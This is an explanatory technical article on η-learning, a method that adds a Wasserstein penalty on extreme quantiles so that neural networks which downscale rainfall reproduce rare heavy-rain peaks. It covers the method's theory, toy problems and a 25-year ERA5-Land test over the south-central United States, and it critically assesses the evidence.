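Below the cutoff, the network learns only from the pairs. The justification is that ordinary days are common, so even a short set of pairs will represent them well. That is reasonable for the usual range of daily rainfall, but less so for seasons the pairs don't cover, and a six-month set omits half the year.

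The cutoff was chosen for convenience, and the method also works with other levels. In a toy problem with two inputs and a known formula, the researchers used levels across the whole distribution but placed about two thirds of them above 0.9, some as high as 0.9999999. They could use such high levels because they could draw a million samples from the formula. With 9,044 days of data, the highest meaningful level is about 0.9999.

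### The case against other measures

Statisticians have many ways to measure the difference between two distributions, and a common choice in machine learning is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = ∫ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) ) dy.

Here p(y) is the density of the reference distribution, which describes how common peaks near y are, and q(y) is the density of the network's peaks. Chang and Sapsis object that the formula multiplies every disagreement by p(y), which is tiny for rare values.

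Suppose, for example, that 1% of days should have a peak above 150 mm, but one network produces such peaks on only 0.1% of days. If we count only whether a day is above or below 150 mm, its divergence is 0.014. A second network produces extreme days at the right rate but puts 40% of days above the true median instead of 50%. If we count only whether a day is above or below the median, its divergence is 0.020. The second network has the worse score, although planners would prefer it.

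Comparing the logarithms of the densities avoids this. A small change Δf in a density f changes its logarithm by about Δf/f, so the same change counts more for rare values, where f is small. Estimating a density of 0.0001 where 0.001 is correct counts as much as estimating 0.01 where 0.1 is correct. Mohamad and Sapsis (2018), in *A sequential sampling strategy for extreme event statistics in nonlinear dynamical systems*, used such a measure to choose which samples to collect next when studying extremes.

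A baseline network that never draws a peak above 90 mm has a density of zero at 150 mm. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the logarithmic measure is infinite. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is also infinite when the network gives no probability to peaks that occur in the reference distribution. This is normal at the start of η-learning, because the network has seen few extremes or none. An infinite score can't guide training because it doesn't show whether the network has improved. If the network's highest peak rises from 90 to 100 mm, the score stays infinite, but the gap at the top quantile in the Wasserstein distance falls from 60 to 50 mm, so training can continue in that direction.

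I would put more weight on this second argument than on the first.

The full Wasserstein distance also gives the top 1% of days only 1% of the weight, so it emphasises the tail only once the cutoff removes the other days. Restricting the Kullback–Leibler divergence to the tail in the same way would still leave it infinite wherever the network produces no peaks, though Chang and Sapsis acknowledge that numerical workarounds exist. They also prove, under strong assumptions, that the Wasserstein distance closely tracks the average error on extreme days.

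Penalties of this type were already in use for rainfall. In *Downscaling Extreme Precipitation with Wasserstein Regularized Diffusion*, Liu, Doss-Gollin and colleagues (2024) added a Wasserstein penalty to a diffusion model, which generates a map by removing noise in steps. The model turns gauge and reanalysis data with points 30 to 50 km apart into maps with points 1 km apart, and the penalty was meant to reduce its bias at extreme intensities. They report that the model recovered tropical storms and cold fronts better than earlier generative methods. η-learning also uses the penalty to bring in information about extremes that the training pairs don't contain.

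### The training procedure

The objective is easy to write down but awkward to minimise, because the distribution of peaks depends on thousands of maps at once and changes whenever the network does. Chang and Sapsis handle this with a procedure they call Inference-Informed Continual Training:

1. Train the network on the pairs alone. The result is the baseline network.
2. Run this network over all the coarse maps, record the highest value on each detailed map it produces, and sort the days by that value.
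3. For each chosen quantile level, pick the day at that rank. With 9,044 days, the 0.99 level belongs to day 8,954, counting from the driest peak upwards. Note which grid cell holds that day's highest value.
4. Compare the value in each of these cells with the reference quantile for the same level, average the gaps and multiply by λ. Add the squared error on the pairs, and adjust the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the total.
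5. Repeat step 4 with the same days and cells. After every ω adjustments, return to step 2 and make a new selection.

In the rainfall tests, ω was 30.

Suppose the day at the 0.99 level has a peak of 90 mm and the reference quantile is 150 mm. Step 4 then pushes up the rain in a single cell on that day. The penalty uses absolute differences, so a cell that is 60 mm too low gets the same push as one that is 5 mm too low, though the push has to continue for longer. The squared error on the pairs, by contrast, pushes back strongly against large departures from the training maps and hardly at all against small ones.

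Pushing up one cell can produce a whole storm because the network is convolutional, meaning it applies the same small filters everywhere on the map. Changing a filter to make one cell wetter usually makes neighbouring cells wetter too, along with similar places on other days. The penalty does not require this effect. It would be just as small for a network that could raise one cell without changing its neighbours or spoiling the training maps.

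The days that become extreme are the ones the network already ranks highest. The method uses this ranking to turn a list of frequencies into storms on particular days, which is sensible if the coarse map contains signs of heavy rain. But when a violent downpour falls between the points of the coarse map, the network may rank that day low and assign its extreme peak to another day. The penalty can't reveal this swap, and the squared error can reveal it only if the day is among the 180 pairs.

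### What goes wrong without pre-training

A network that starts with random parameters ranks the days more or less at random. A day of drizzle could land at the 0.999 level, and the penalty would then push its peak towards the highest values in the reference distribution. If the pairs include that day or similar ones, the squared error pushes the peak back down. At the next refresh, different days might fill the top ranks, restarting the conflict. Chang and Sapsis describe the result as oscillating or unstable training.

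Pre-training on the pairs gives the network a usable ranking of the days before the penalty begins. The ranking only has to be roughly right, so it doesn't matter at this stage that the baseline network's peaks are far too low. The researchers regard pre-training and the regular refreshes as the main safeguards.

The maximum causes a separate instability. It depends on one cell out of 12,800, and a small adjustment can move it to another cell. If the penalty followed the maximum at every step, it could push up one cell, then another, then the first again. Recording the cell in step 3 and keeping it fixed until the next refresh gives each push time to take effect. An observable such as the average over the map wouldn't need this, because every cell contributes to it.

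Between refreshes the penalty is slightly out of date, because the selected days may no longer have the ranks the program chose them for. A small ω keeps the selection current but requires more passes over the full set of coarse maps.

### Choosing λ

The size and direction of each adjustment come from a gradient, which describes how the objective would change if each internal number changed slightly. The objective has two terms, so its gradient has two parts, and λ scales the part from the penalty. Chang and Sapsis suggest making the two parts about equally long early in η-learning:

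λ = ‖∇L_pairs‖ / (‖∇L_penalty‖ + ε).

L_pairs is the squared-error term, L_penalty is the Wasserstein term before scaling, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. In a made-up example with lengths of 2 and 50, λ should be about 0.04. A program can also recalculate λ during training.

Right after pre-training, the network fits the pairs well, so the squared-error gradient may be close to zero, and the rule would then set λ close to zero too. The rule gives a more useful value a few steps later, when the penalty has begun to pull the network away from the pairs.

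For the rainfall tests, the researchers set λ, the weight on the penalty, to 1. The effect of this value depends on the unit of rainfall, because the squared error is in squared units and the penalty is in unsquared units. Switching from millimetres to centimetres would divide the squared error by 100 but the penalty by only 10, so the same λ would give the penalty ten times as much relative weight.

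The evidence that λ hardly matters comes from the toy problem with two inputs. The researchers varied λ from 0.0001 to 10 with everything else fixed, and the network's distribution stayed close to the true one throughout. This is reassuring about the distribution, which the penalty controls directly, but it is weaker evidence about rainfall maps, where the main concern is how much accuracy on individual days the network loses as λ rises.

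No value of λ can resolve a conflict caused by a bad ranking. λ changes the size of the penalty's gradient but not its direction, so with a smaller λ the penalty would still push the drizzle day towards 200 mm, only more slowly.

### Why the selection saves memory

A network produces a map through a long series of calculations. Learning from the map requires storing the intermediate results, which the network could otherwise discard as it goes, because the program works backwards through them to find the gradient. Storing them for 9,044 detailed maps at once would take a lot of memory.

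The average gap depends only on the days at the chosen quantile levels, so the program can work backwards through those days and ignore the rest. The result is exact when the selection of days is refreshed and becomes approximate only as the selection goes out of date. Chang and Sapsis give two figures for the number of selected days in the rainfall tests. They assume a cutoff near 0.975 and about 226 levels when estimating the computation required, but report a cutoff of 0.989 and 102 levels in their experimental details. The selection is therefore either 2.5% or 1.1% of the days.

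It saves computing time too. For the most expensive case, a refresh at every step, the researchers put the extra cost of the penalty per step at

N·C_f + N log N + n_q·(C_f + C_b), up to constant factors.

N is the number of coarse maps, n_q is the number of selected days, and C_f and C_b are the amounts of compute needed for the forward and backward calculations for one map. The N log N term is for sorting. If the backward calculation takes twice as much compute as the forward one, then learning from all 9,044 days would take as much compute as 27,132 forward calculations per step, leaving out the sorting. With 226 selected days, this falls to 9,722 with a refresh at every step, and to an average of about 980 with a refresh every 30 steps, less than 4% of the compute needed to learn from all days.

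η-learning uses the penalty and the reference distribution only during training, so the finished network is as fast as the baseline network.

### Where the reference distribution can come from

The procedure takes ν₀ as given. Chang and Sapsis acknowledge that this may look ad hoc, and they list four possible sources.

Theory can supply the distribution for some physical systems. Mathematicians have derived approximate distributions for weakly nonlinear systems and for systems driven by random forces, such as sea waves and mechanical vibrations. In statistical physics, the Gibbs hypothesis links the probability of a state to its energy. None of these results gives the distribution of the highest daily rainfall over a region the size of several American states, so a planner is unlikely to be able to get it from theory.

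Unlabelled data, which lack the matched inputs and correct answers needed for training pairs, are more promising for rainfall. Detailed rainfall maps with no corresponding coarse maps, for example, would still show how often each peak occurs. The main rainfall test imitates this case by using 25 years of peaks and six months of pairs. A century of readings from a single rain gauge would be less useful, because they record the rain at only one place. Researchers would first have to estimate the regional distribution from many gauges.

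Another option is to use a known family of distributions. Researchers have long used α-stable distributions for rainfall amounts and earthquake strength, and max-stable distributions, which include the GEV, for the highest sea levels and for financial risks. The family sets the general form of the curve, but researchers still have to estimate its parameters from data, and a short record leaves the shape uncertain. Some distributions in these families have tails so heavy that their average is infinite. The Wasserstein distance isn't defined for those, so they would need an upper limit before η-learning could use them.

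When none of these is available, the user can assume a distribution and see what storms would be consistent with it. In a separate experiment, the researchers did this with a GEV that they deliberately gave a heavier tail than the record supports. The resulting maps show what extreme days could look like if large peaks occurred as often as that distribution implies.

The algorithm runs the same way whichever source the user chooses for the reference distribution ν₀. It doesn't check ν₀ against real rainfall, so a network that perfectly matches a mistaken ν₀ still gets the best possible score on the penalty. If the assumed tail is wrong, the generated storms will be too large or too small.

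## What the mathematics guarantees and what it leaves undetermined

If the reference distribution is exactly right and the network learns to match it, the network produces 200 mm peaks as often as they really occur, but it may still produce them on the wrong days. Chang and Sapsis prove that the peaks also fall on the right days if the network's errors meet certain conditions. Their two toy problems show what can happen when the errors don't meet those conditions.

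### How the distance relates to daily errors

As before, y is the true peak on a given day and ŷ is the network's. The proofs rest on two inequalities:

|mean of y − mean of ŷ| ≤ W₁ ≤ mean of |y − ŷ|.

The left inequality holds because turning one distribution into the other shifts the mean by the difference between the two means, and the average distance moved can't be smaller than that shift. The right inequality holds because one way to turn the network's distribution into the true one is to move each of the network's values to the true value for the same day. The average distance moved is then the average daily gap, and the smallest possible average distance can't be larger than that.

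Sagiv (2019) proved both inequalities for approximations of physical systems, without focusing on extremes, in *The Wasserstein Distances Between Pushed-Forward Measures with Applications to Uncertainty Quantification*. Chang and Sapsis credit that paper with the lower bound, though they found the same proof independently.

If two equally common days have true peaks of 20 and 200 mm and the network draws 20 and 90 mm, the difference in means, the average daily gap and W₁ are all 55 mm. Sagiv shows that W₁ always equals the average daily gap when the network never draws more than the true peak. But if the network draws 200 mm on the first day and 20 mm on the second, the true and drawn distributions are identical and W₁ is zero, although the network is 180 mm off on both days. A matched distribution can therefore guarantee correct values on each day only if something rules out such swaps.

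### The conditions that rule out swaps

Theorem 7 is about the extreme days E, and applies to a data-consistent network such as the baseline:

(1 − C)/K · ∫ over E |y − ŷ| dμ ≤ W₁ ≤ (1 + D) · ∫ over E |y − ŷ| dμ.

The integral is the size of the errors on extreme days, weighted by how often those days occur. If the three constants stay fixed, reducing W₁ far enough must reduce this error, and reducing the error must reduce W₁.

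C, the constant below 1 from the theorem on missing examples (Theorem 4), limits the net error on ordinary days to a fraction of the net error on extreme days. D sets the same kind of limit when errors can't cancel, and only has to be finite. K limits how far errors on extreme days cancel one another:

∫ over E |y − ŷ| dμ ≤ K · |∫ over E (y − ŷ) dμ|.

If the network is too low on every extreme day, K can be 1. If it is 60 mm too low on one extreme day and 20 mm too high on another that is equally common, the errors add up to 80 mm but the net error is 40 mm, so K must be at least 2. If it is 60 mm too low on one and 60 mm too high on the other, the net error is zero and no K is large enough.

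With C = 0.5, D = 1 and K = 2, W₁ lies between 0.25 and 2 times the extreme error. Chang and Sapsis call W₁ optimal because of these matching bounds. They calculate C and D only for a simple made-up example and expect the values to depend heavily on the problem, so the width of the range is unknown for a rainfall network.

Theorem 6 describes what happens as W₁ shrinks to zero while the conditions continue to hold with fixed constants. The network's peaks then converge to the true ones "in probability", which means that the chance of an error above any given size falls to zero. The proof gives

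P(|y − ŷ| ≥ t) ≤ K(1 + D)/(1 − C) · W₁/t.

The constants above make the first factor 8, so if W₁ is 0.1 mm, at most 4% of days can have an error of 20 mm or more. But 100-year days are so rare that all of them could be in that 4%. To guarantee an error below 20 mm on at least some of them, W₁ would have to be below about 0.00007 mm. The fixed D requires errors to disappear on both ordinary and extreme days, which a real network can't be expected to achieve.

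The guarantee depends mostly on the condition on K. When the two distributions match exactly, their means match too, so the net errors on ordinary and extreme days must cancel. Because C is below 1, both net errors must then be zero. Large errors in opposite directions could still produce a net error of zero, and only the condition on K excludes them.

For the baseline network the condition is plausible, since the predictions of a network trained without any extremes will probably be too low on nearly all extreme days. It is less plausible after η-learning, which raises the peaks on some days, possibly the wrong ones. Chang and Sapsis acknowledge that the condition is hard to impose during training without more information. Where it can't be assured, they advise treating the generated extremes as candidates that have the right frequencies but may have the wrong place, time or cause.

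### The result for η-learning itself

Theorem 9 covers the network that η-learning produces, whose peaks are ŷ_η. It assumes that the baseline network's average error on ordinary days contributes at most ε₁, and that the two networks differ on those days by at most ε₂, again on average. As K approaches 1,

| W₁ − ∫ over E |y − ŷ_η| dμ | ≤ ε₁ + ε₂.

If ε₁ and ε₂ are small compared with the error on extreme days, W₁ is nearly the same as that error, so training that reduces one also reduces the other. In the earlier example of a network 60 mm too low on the top 1% of days, the extreme error was only 0.6 mm. If the baseline's peaks are off by 2 mm on a typical ordinary day, ε₁ is about 2 mm, and the theorem allows W₁ to be zero while the 60 mm shortfall remains.

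The theorem also assumes that the reference distribution is the true one. It uses the full Wasserstein distance, but training on the rainfall data minimises only the part above the cutoff.

Even a perfect version of these theorems would guarantee only the right peak on each day. To extend them to whole maps, the observable would have to be *bi-Lipschitz*, meaning that its values for any two maps differ by an amount comparable to the difference between the maps. The maximum doesn't have this property, since moving a storm changes the map but not its peak. Chang and Sapsis note in their supplement that a single number summarising many generally can't have it.

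### A hidden peak

The first toy problem is the earlier one, where the 100 training points miss a narrow peak, here on a surface with five bumps. Chang and Sapsis gave η-learning the true distribution of the surface's heights and trained 20 networks, changing only their random starting values. The networks fitted the surface well where they had data, and the heights they predicted followed the right distribution, but they put the highest point in very different places.

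The true peak is at (2.02, −2.02), 2.86 from the origin. The networks' peaks averaged (−0.11, −0.46), with a root-mean-square distance of 3.99 from that average. These figures imply a root-mean-square distance of about 4.8 from the true peak. For points drawn at random from the input distribution, it would be about 5.3, so the networks did only slightly better than guessing.

The scatter arises because inputs can land equally often on bumps in different places. The inputs follow a round bell curve centred on the origin, so a bump can move around the origin at a fixed distance without changing how often inputs land on it. It can also move further out, where inputs are rarer, if it widens to compensate. The training points rule out a bump at their own locations, but neither they nor the distribution determine where else it is.

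Chang and Sapsis attribute the misplaced peaks to training that doesn't enforce the assumptions of Theorem 6. Which assumption fails depends on where the false peak appears. If the network moves a peak from one extreme day to another, its errors in E have opposite signs, which violates the condition on K. If it moves the peak to an ordinary day, outside E, its errors in E all have the same sign, so K can be 1. But the false peak then adds as much outside E as the missing peak removes inside it, so C is 1 instead of below 1, and ε₂ is about as large as the error that Theorem 9 is meant to control.

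The same difficulty affects programs that learn to translate one kind of image into another by matching distributions. *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a bell curve. Reflecting every input around the mean leaves the distribution unchanged, so a program that reflects each input before translating it matches the target distribution as well as a correct program does. With images, this kind of error could turn a handwritten 4 into some other digit.

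They also prove that a single matched pair can be enough to identify the right translation if the translation is reversible and each input feature affects the outputs in a suitably sparse pattern. η-learning has 180 pairs in the rainfall tests, but the proof doesn't apply to it, because a coarse map doesn't determine the detailed one and the method matches only the distribution of peaks, not of whole maps.

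Shrestha and colleagues describe an older remedy that looks easier to adapt. It matches a separate distribution for each labelled group of examples, so far fewer wrong translations fit them all. For rainfall, a user might supply a reference distribution for each season or state. A network could then no longer satisfy the penalty by moving autumn's extremes to spring.

### One number for two components

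In the second toy problem, the network has to produce two values, u₁ and u₂. The first is the same bumpy surface as before, and the second is a gentle wave that never exceeds 0.1 in size. The observable combines them:

g = 2|u₁| + ½|u₂|.

An observable value of g = 1 could come from u₁ = 0.5 and u₂ = 0, from u₁ = 0.4 and u₂ = 0.4, or from u₁ = −0.5 and u₂ = 0. In the true system, u₂ never contributes more than 0.05 to g, but the network has no evidence of this where it has no training points. The trained networks matched the distribution of g closely, but they distorted the extreme region more than in the first problem, especially in u₁, because an error in one component can offset an error in the other.

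Matching the distribution of peaks leaves much more undetermined in a rainfall map, because the peak is only one of its 12,800 values. The peak also does not show what caused the rain. Suppose autumn hurricanes and spring thunderstorms each cause half of a region's 200 mm days. A network that generated all of them as spring thunderstorms could match the distribution of peaks exactly, but a planner who relied on it would prepare for the wrong season and probably for too small a flooded area. Chang and Sapsis count this among the method's central limitations and suggest adding further observables, information about place and time, or physical constraints such as conservation laws.

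### Whether the scatter is useful

Chang and Sapsis see the scatter as a measure of what the data cannot reveal. They propose training many networks and sorting the generated extremes by location, timing or pattern. Researchers would then run detailed simulations or experiments on representative cases and use the results to refine or reject them.

This way of working has a precedent. Researchers at Brown University and MIT, including Sapsis, combined machine learning with sequential sampling, which uses the data collected so far to choose the next sample (Brown University, 2022). Such methods work poorly if the first samples contain no extremes, because the search then starts more or less at random. Candidates from η-learning could serve as starting points.

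The case for running new simulations is strong. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example in which all the training data come from one place, where the outcomes are coin flips unrelated to a hidden fact. At a second place, the outcome is the hidden fact itself, so one observation there reveals what no amount of data from the first place could. Similarly, a thousand more training points that avoid the hidden peak would not locate it, but one simulation at the peak would.

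It is less clear that the ensemble is a good guide to where to look. Young also analyses networks that fit their examples exactly, and finds that their disagreement depends on the scale of the random starting values. Doubling the scale doubles the spread, even though knowledge of the world has not changed. If 15 out of 20 networks put a storm over Texas, it does not follow that the chance of it being there is 75%. Training thousands of networks in the same way would only measure the same spread more precisely.

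An ensemble can also miss possibilities because its members share their design, their training pairs and their reference distribution. In a synthetic-data experiment in *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) found that ensemble members disagreed little in a region where the true function was hard to learn, even though the ensemble made a systematic error there. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that separately initialized networks converged to very similar predictions, even on unfamiliar data where their errors grew. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) offers some evidence to the contrary. In its experiments, randomness in training appeared to account for most of the uncertainty that comes from limited knowledge.

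In the first toy problem, the ensemble covered the true peak because the peak was 2.6 from the ensemble's average position and the spread was 3.99. This test was easy to pass because the ensemble's peaks were scattered almost as widely as the inputs. The published rainfall tests include no such ensemble, and networks trained on rainfall may agree more closely because they all learn to rank the days from the same 180 pairs. They might then all miss the same downpour between the points of the coarse map, and nobody would think to simulate it.

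Researchers could test this by running a fine-scale weather model on days selected using the ensemble and on an equal number of days chosen at random. If the ensemble is a useful guide, the selected days should produce clearly more extreme rain than the random days.

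## The rainfall test on 25 years of United States data

In the toy problems, Chang and Sapsis could check each network against a known formula. No formula gives the rain on a particular day, so for the rainfall test they used a 25-year record and left nearly all of its detailed maps out of the training pairs.

### The record and the region

The test uses hourly ERA5-Land rainfall from 1999 to 2023. Chang and Sapsis downloaded the data for the whole country and cut out a block between 30.8° and 38.7°N and between 97.6° and 81.7°W, roughly from Oklahoma City to western South Carolina. The block measures about 890 by 1,460 km, a sixth of the area of the 48 contiguous states. Each map has 12,800 points, spaced 0.1° apart in 80 rows and 160 columns.

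The block has no coastline. That may be deliberate, since ECMWF masks out the oceans in ERA5-Land and a coastal block would have gaps. The test therefore leaves out the Gulf Coast. New Orleans, which Katrina flooded, lies a little under 100 km south of the block.

Merging the hourly maps into daily ones produced 9,044 maps, 87 fewer than there were days in those years. Keeping every tenth point in each direction gave coarse maps of 8 by 16 points. The 180 training pairs came from the first half of 1999, before the usual peak of the Atlantic hurricane season. The baseline network and the η-learning network had the same convolutional design and training settings.

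The penalty's cutoff, τ = 0.989, corresponds to a peak of 150. At that cutoff, 1.1% of days count as extreme, so 180 days would include about two on average. If the days were independent, the chance of including none would be 0.989¹⁸⁰, or about 14%. The pairs may well contain one or two storms above 150.

### Daily totals or hourly amounts

For each cell, Chang and Sapsis took the highest of the 24 hourly values. In ERA5-Land this gives something close to the day's total, whereas in many weather datasets it would give the rain in the wettest hour. The difference arises because ECMWF adds up the rain from midnight UTC, so the value for noon is all the rain since midnight. If 10 mm falls in each of three hours and the rest of the day is dry, the values rise to 10, 20 and then 30 mm. Their maximum is the daily total of 30 mm, although no hour had more than 10 mm. DKRZ, the German climate computing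 centre, has to subtract consecutive values to get hourly amounts, according to its *ECMWF Reanalysis Products*.

A value of 150 is therefore a daily total, provided the researchers used the running totals directly. ECMWF supplies the depth in metres, so they must have converted it to millimetres. The size of the number also supports a daily total, because 150 mm in one hour, averaged over a cell about 9 km wide, would be extraordinary and would hardly occur in the region on four days a year.

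ECMWF gives a day's complete total the time stamp 00:00 of the following day. Google, which publishes its own daily version of the data, therefore reads each day's rain from the first value of the next day. If a user instead groups the hourly values by date, each group contains the previous day's full total and the current day's first 23 running totals, and the maximum is the largest of these. A cell with 150 mm on Monday and no rain on Tuesday would then show up to 150 mm on both days' maps.

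Chang and Sapsis describe this step only as taking the maximum over 24-hour intervals. If their intervals followed the calendar date, many storms appear in the record twice, and its hundred wettest maps come from considerably fewer than a hundred days of rain. ECMWF's daily ERA5-Land product leaves out accumulated variables such as rainfall, so users have to choose the intervals themselves.

### How detailed the detailed maps are

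The land model that produces ERA5-Land runs on a 9 km grid, but ECMWF interpolates its rainfall input from the 31 km grid of ERA5. The block covers about 1.3 million square kilometres, so it contains roughly 1,350 ERA5 grid points. The 12,800 values on each detailed map are a smooth interpolation of those. η-learning therefore has to recover only about ten times as many independent values as the coarse map contains, although the detailed map has a hundred times as many grid points.

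Each value is also an average over a grid cell. The company mundialis, which distributes a finer version of the data, warns that observations often apply to a single point, so comparing them with these averages needs care. The averaging affects heavy rain most. Glawion, Polz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Global spatio-temporal ERA5 precipitation downscaling to km and sub-hourly scale* that reanalyses lack the resolution to capture how rain varies in space and time, and that they miss intense local downpours.

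NOAA's *Tennessee 24 Hour Precipitation* (2021) confirms a state record of 20.73 inches (527 mm) at McEwen on 21 August 2021, within the test region and period. The highest cell in the researchers' 25 years of data must be below 258 mm, because they designed their assumed distribution to extend beyond the data and cut it off at that value. A network could therefore generate rain well above anything in the data and still fall far short of what a gauge in the region has measured.

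### The distribution of peaks

The baseline network's peaks are far too low. η-learning's peaks closely follow the true distribution above 150 mm, the only range the penalty covers. Chang and Sapsis found that η-learning's distribution was also closer to the truth than the baseline's below 150 mm. The shared filters may explain this, since an adjustment that makes the wettest days wetter will also affect days ranked just below them.

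The match above 150 mm is hardly evidence about rainfall, because the researchers took the reference distribution from the peaks of the same 9,044 detailed maps that they used for scoring. The penalty compared 102 quantile levels above the cutoff, and the record has about 100 days above it, so training in effect pushed the network to reproduce a ranked list of the record's hundred highest peaks. The match is good evidence that the training procedure works, which was far from certain because the procedure can be unstable.

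A much simpler correction would also match the list. One could rank the baseline network's maps by their peaks and scale the rain on each of the top hundred so that its peak equals the reference value at the same rank. If a map peaked at 90 mm and the reference value at its rank was 150 mm, all its rain would increase by two thirds. The tail would then be exact without further training. To justify the penalty, η-learning would have to outperform these scaled maps on something other than the peaks, but the main test compares it only with the unscaled baseline.

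### Storms in the wrong place and on the wrong day

Chang and Sapsis show maps for three selected days. On two of them, a violent storm occurred that the baseline network largely missed, while η-learning produced a storm of about the right strength but slightly misplaced. On the other day, η-learning produced an extreme storm, but the true map had none.

They don't regard the false storm as a failure, because the reference distribution contains no dates or places. That is fair if the maps are meant as scenarios, but less reassuring for ordinary downscaling, where the detailed map should show what fell on that day. If the network produces the right number of days above 150 mm, each extreme storm it puts on a quiet day also means that it misses one on a day that was extreme. Counting how many of the hundred wettest days η-learning identified would be more informative than any three maps.

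### Errors over the whole map

The researchers also compared complete maps with two scores. The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error over all cells and days. Structural similarity compares the two maps in small windows of 7 by 7 cells and reaches 1 when they are identical. The table gives both scores for all days and for groups of days with low or high true peaks.

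| Days, by true peak | Number of days | Baseline error (mm) | η-learning error (mm) | Increase | Baseline similarity | η-learning similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9,044 | 2.878 | 3.112 | 8.1% | 0.947 | 0.944 |
| Lowest 70% | 6,331 | 1.739 | 1.847 | 6.2% | 0.966 | 0.964 |
| Lowest 90% | 8,139 | 2.344 | 2.507 | 6.9% | 0.954 | 0.951 |
| Highest 5% | 453 | 6.469 | 7.130 | 10.2% | 0.877 | 0.873 |
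| Highest 2.5% | 227 | 7.192 | 7.932 | 10.3% | 0.876 | 0.873 |
| Highest 1% | 91 | 7.904 | 8.632 | 9.2% | 0.871 | 0.869 |

η-learning has the larger error in every group, and the increase is greatest on the wet days it was designed for. The baseline's maps for those days lack heavy rain. Had η-learning added the missing rain in the right cells, its error there would have fallen below the baseline's. It rose by 9% to 10% instead, so much of the added rain was probably in the wrong cells, where the double penalty applies. A network trained only to minimise squared error is hard to beat on squared error, and a modest increase is no disgrace. But the figures don't support the idea that η-learning recovered the storms that actually happened.

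Squaring the errors in the table and multiplying by the number of days in each group shows that about half of the extra squared error comes from the 90% of days with the lowest true peaks, and only about 9% from the wettest 1%. Per day, however, the extra squared error is about 15 times as large on the wettest days as on that lower 90%.

Neither score is very sensitive to the peak. A 100 mm error in one of a map's 12,800 cells adds 10,000 / 12,800, or about 0.8, to the map's mean squared error. The baseline's mean squared error on the wettest 1% of days is 62.

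Structural similarity is more forgiving still. In each window w, the standard formula multiplies a comparison of the average rain by a comparison of the pattern:

SSIM = [(2·m̂·m + C₁) / (m̂² + m² + C₁)] · [(2·cov + C₂) / (ŝ² + s² + C₂)].

Here m is the true average in the window, s² is the true variance and cov is the covariance of the two maps. The hats mark the network's values. The constants C₁ = (0.01L)² and C₂ = (0.03L)² prevent division by zero, where L is the range of values in the true maps. If L is about 250 mm, C₂ is about 56. Suppose the true rain in a window has a standard deviation of 3 mm and a network predicts the true average everywhere in that window. The network scores 56 / (9 + 56), or about 0.86, even though it has missed the pattern altogether.

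A storm's location barely affects the similarity averaged over the map. A storm 10 cells across touches about 2% of the windows. Moving it to another part of the region affects roughly 4% of them, so the similarity falls by only around 0.04 even if all of those windows score zero. Chang and Sapsis conclude that η-learning mainly reduces accuracy in the amounts of rain and preserves local structure. The scores rule out a general collapse into unrealistic patterns, but a planner can't infer from a similarity of 0.94 that the storms are in sensible places.

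### Two statistics outside the training objective

A better check uses properties of the storms that the researchers did not supply. Chang and Sapsis calculated two such statistics for every map, with thresholds t between 154 and 214 mm. Writing uᵢ for the rain in cell i, they are

conditional mean = (sum of uᵢ over cells with uᵢ ≥ t) / (number of cells with uᵢ ≥ t),

weighted coverage = (sum of uᵢ over cells with uᵢ ≥ t) / (sum of uᵢ over all cells).

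The conditional mean is the average rainfall in the cells above the threshold. Weighted coverage is the share of a map's total rain that falls in those cells. The researchers compared the distribution of each statistic over the 9,044 maps with the true distribution.

η-learning did better than the baseline on the conditional mean at all the thresholds. This is encouraging, but the statistic isn't independent of the peak. If a map's peak is 200 mm and the threshold is 154 mm, the conditional mean has to lie between 154 and 200 mm, however the storm looks. A network with the right peaks can't go far wrong, and a baseline that rarely reaches the threshold can't do well.

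Coverage is a harder test because it depends on how much of the map has extreme rain. For example, a hypothetical map might average 3 mm of rain per cell, for a total of 38,400 mm. If only one cell exceeds the 154 mm threshold, with 200 mm, coverage is 0.5%. If 30 cells exceed it, with an average of 170 mm, coverage is 13%, though the peak could still be 200 mm.

At the lower thresholds, η-learning's distribution of coverage was further from the truth than the baseline's. As the threshold rose, the baseline's distribution shrank to a spike at zero because its maps contained no rain that heavy, while η-learning's remained a usable approximation. The baseline's advantage at low thresholds means less than it seems to, because the true coverage above 154 mm is zero on about 99% of days, and a network that never generates such rain gets all of those days right.

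The result is still relevant to one of the planner's questions, how large an area an extreme storm would cover. η-learning produces areas of extreme rain where the baseline produces none, a gain that the list of peaks didn't guarantee. However, the sizes of those areas are unreliable at the lower thresholds. Even these thresholds are above 150 mm, so the errors affect the storms that the penalty was meant to improve.

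### Generating new coarse maps

So far every coarse map came from a real day. In a further experiment, Chang and Sapsis generated new ones with flow matching, a method for training a network to turn random noise into realistic examples. Training starts with a map of pure noise z and a real map x, and mixes them in proportions set by a number t between 0 and 1:

x_t = (1 − t)·z + t·x.

As t goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from noise to the real map, with velocity x − z. The network takes x_t and t as input and learns to predict this velocity from many random combinations of noise and real maps. To generate a new map, a program starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted velocity in small steps until t reaches 1. The researchers used 200 steps.

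They trained one flow-matching model on the 9,044 coarse maps and another on the 180 detailed maps, and drew 9,044 samples from each. They then passed the coarse samples through the η-learning network from the main test, without retraining it.

The peaks in the coarse samples were too low because a coarse grid misses most local maxima. The model trained on 180 detailed maps also reproduced the distribution of peaks poorly. After η-learning added detail to the coarse samples, the distribution of their peaks was close to the true one, including in the tail.

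Chang and Sapsis attributed the detailed model's poor result to its short record and tested this by training further models on 2.5, 10 and 25 years of detailed maps. With more data, the ordinary part of the distribution came closer to the true one and the tail grew heavier. The 25-year model's tail fell off at about the same rate as the true tail. This supports their explanation, and it shows that an ordinary generative model can produce a similar tail when trained on 25 years of detailed maps. They say they didn't intend these models as competitors to η-learning, since it had only half a year of detailed maps.

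The comparison with the half-year model is uneven in the other direction, because that model had only 180 maps, while the combination that beat it also had 25 years of coarse maps and the frequencies of the peaks over 25 years. The combination's advantage shows that the extra information is valuable and that η-learning can use it. A fairer comparison would be with a method that uses the same information in another way, for example by stretching the half-year model's samples to match the list of peaks.

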